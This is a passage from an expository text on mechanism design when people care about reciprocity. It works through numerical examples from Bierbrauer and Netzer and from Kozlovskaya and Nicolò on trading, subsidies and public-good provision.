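where πᵢ is their expected money, κᵢ their kindness to the other person, κⱼ the other's kindness to them, and yᵢ the weight they put on reciprocity. Ben is kind to Ann if he gives her more than the midpoint between the most and the least he could have given her, leaving out choices that are worse for both.

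Suppose a seller's cost is 0 or 80 and a buyer's value is 20 or 100, with all four combinations equally likely. The designer wants them to trade unless the cost exceeds the value, at a price halfway between the two (10, 50 or 90). A selfish buyer with a value of 100 would lie, because they would gain 50 or 10 by telling the truth, an average of 30, but 90 or nothing by claiming a value of 20, an average of 45.

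Reciprocity alone does not prevent this lie. An honest seller leaves the buyer with 17.5 on average. The seller could have raised that to 30 by always claiming a cost of 0, or lowered it to 5 by always claiming 80. Honesty gives the buyer the midpoint of these two amounts, so it is neither kind nor unkind, and the buyer has no reason to reward or punish the seller for it.

The remedy is to tempt the seller with another message, which adds 40 to the price of 90. The greediest seller would now leave the buyer with −15 on average, so the midpoint falls to 7.5, and an honest seller gives the buyer 10 more than the midpoint. If the buyer's y is 0.1, they value each unit of the seller's money at 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit of their own. Claiming a value of 20 would still gain the buyer 15, but it would cost the seller 25, so the buyer tells the truth. A similar temptation for the buyer keeps the seller honest,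 and in equilibrium neither of them gives in.

Bierbrauer and Netzer prove that the designer can achieve every efficient rule this way if the designer knows the weights and nothing limits how strongly people feel kindness. But people's behaviour depends on the weights. If the weight y is 0.09, a buyer whose value is 20 would give in to the temptation to take the seller's money. If y is above 0.22, the same buyer would claim a value of 100 as a favour to the seller.

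If each participant might be selfish, the designer cannot exactly implement any rule that depends on values and costs and that selfish people would break, because they would accept the temptation. But if selfish people are rare, the outcome can still be efficient nearly all the time.

### Making kindness irrelevant

A designer can make the weights irrelevant without knowing them. The cheapest mechanism for selfish people doesn't do this. In the trading example, it gives both sides 2.50 and sets prices of 25, 50 and 75. A buyer with a value of 100 then earns the same by telling the truth as by claiming a value of 20. An honest seller is only looking after their own interests, so the buyer will lie if they feel even slight resentment.

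Bierbrauer and Netzer change the payments so that a seller with no costs always earns 40 and one with a cost of 80 always breaks even. A buyer with a value of 100 always earns 40, and one with a value of 20 always breaks even. The average subsidy is still 5, but the designer now pays 20 in two cases and collects 20 in a third. Neither person's report affects what the other gets, so gratitude and resentment give no one a reason to lie.

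Bierbrauer, Ockenfels and colleagues (2014) found in an experiment that a mechanism designed to withstand unknown social preferences successfully controlled behaviour. Such a mechanism is more profitable than a conventional one only if people depart from selfishness often enough.

Changing the payments may be impossible if the designer cannot cover a deficit. Kozlovskaya and Nicolò (2019), in *Public Good Provision Mechanisms and Reciprocity*, change the order of the reports instead. Suppose a council may build Carol and Dan a footbridge that costs 100, and each values it at 40 or 100 with equal probability. The council builds it if at least one reports 100. If only one does, that person pays 60 and the other pays 40. If both do, each pays 40 and the council adds 20. Selfish people can do no better than tell the truth, and each then gains 25 on average.

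Dan could raise Carol's average to 30 by always reporting 100. Always reporting 40 would cut her average to 20 but also cut his own to 15, so the model excludes that choice from the measure of his kindness. Honesty is then the least generous of the remaining choices, and Carol regards it as unkind. According to the formulas of Kozlovskaya and Nicolò, she retaliates by always reporting 40 if her y is above 0.8. If both have a y of at least 0.06, there is also an equilibrium in which both always report 40 and the council never builds the bridge.

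If Dan reports first and Carol hears his answer, a low report can protect him, because Carol might answer a report of 100 with a false 40 and leave him paying 60. Always reporting 40 therefore no longer hurts both of them in every case, so it now counts toward the midpoint, which falls from 27.5 to 25. Honesty becomes neutral, and telling the truth is an equilibrium however much they care about reciprocity. The equilibrium in which both always report 40 disappears. The result covers only two people, and it restores the honesty that selfish people would have shown anyway.

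### A motive the designer can switch off

A preference for honesty that only breaks ties doesn't need this kind of repair. If it would interfere with a mechanism that works among selfish people, the designer can use neutral labels, and the mechanism works as before. Honesty can therefore expand the set of rules a designer can implement, as in Dutta and Sen's theorem, without removing any.

Neutral labels have no such effect on goodwill, because goodwill concerns what people get rather than what they say. A beginner in the hiring problem who wants a colleague to have the better contract will choose "Option B" at least as readily as a selfish one.
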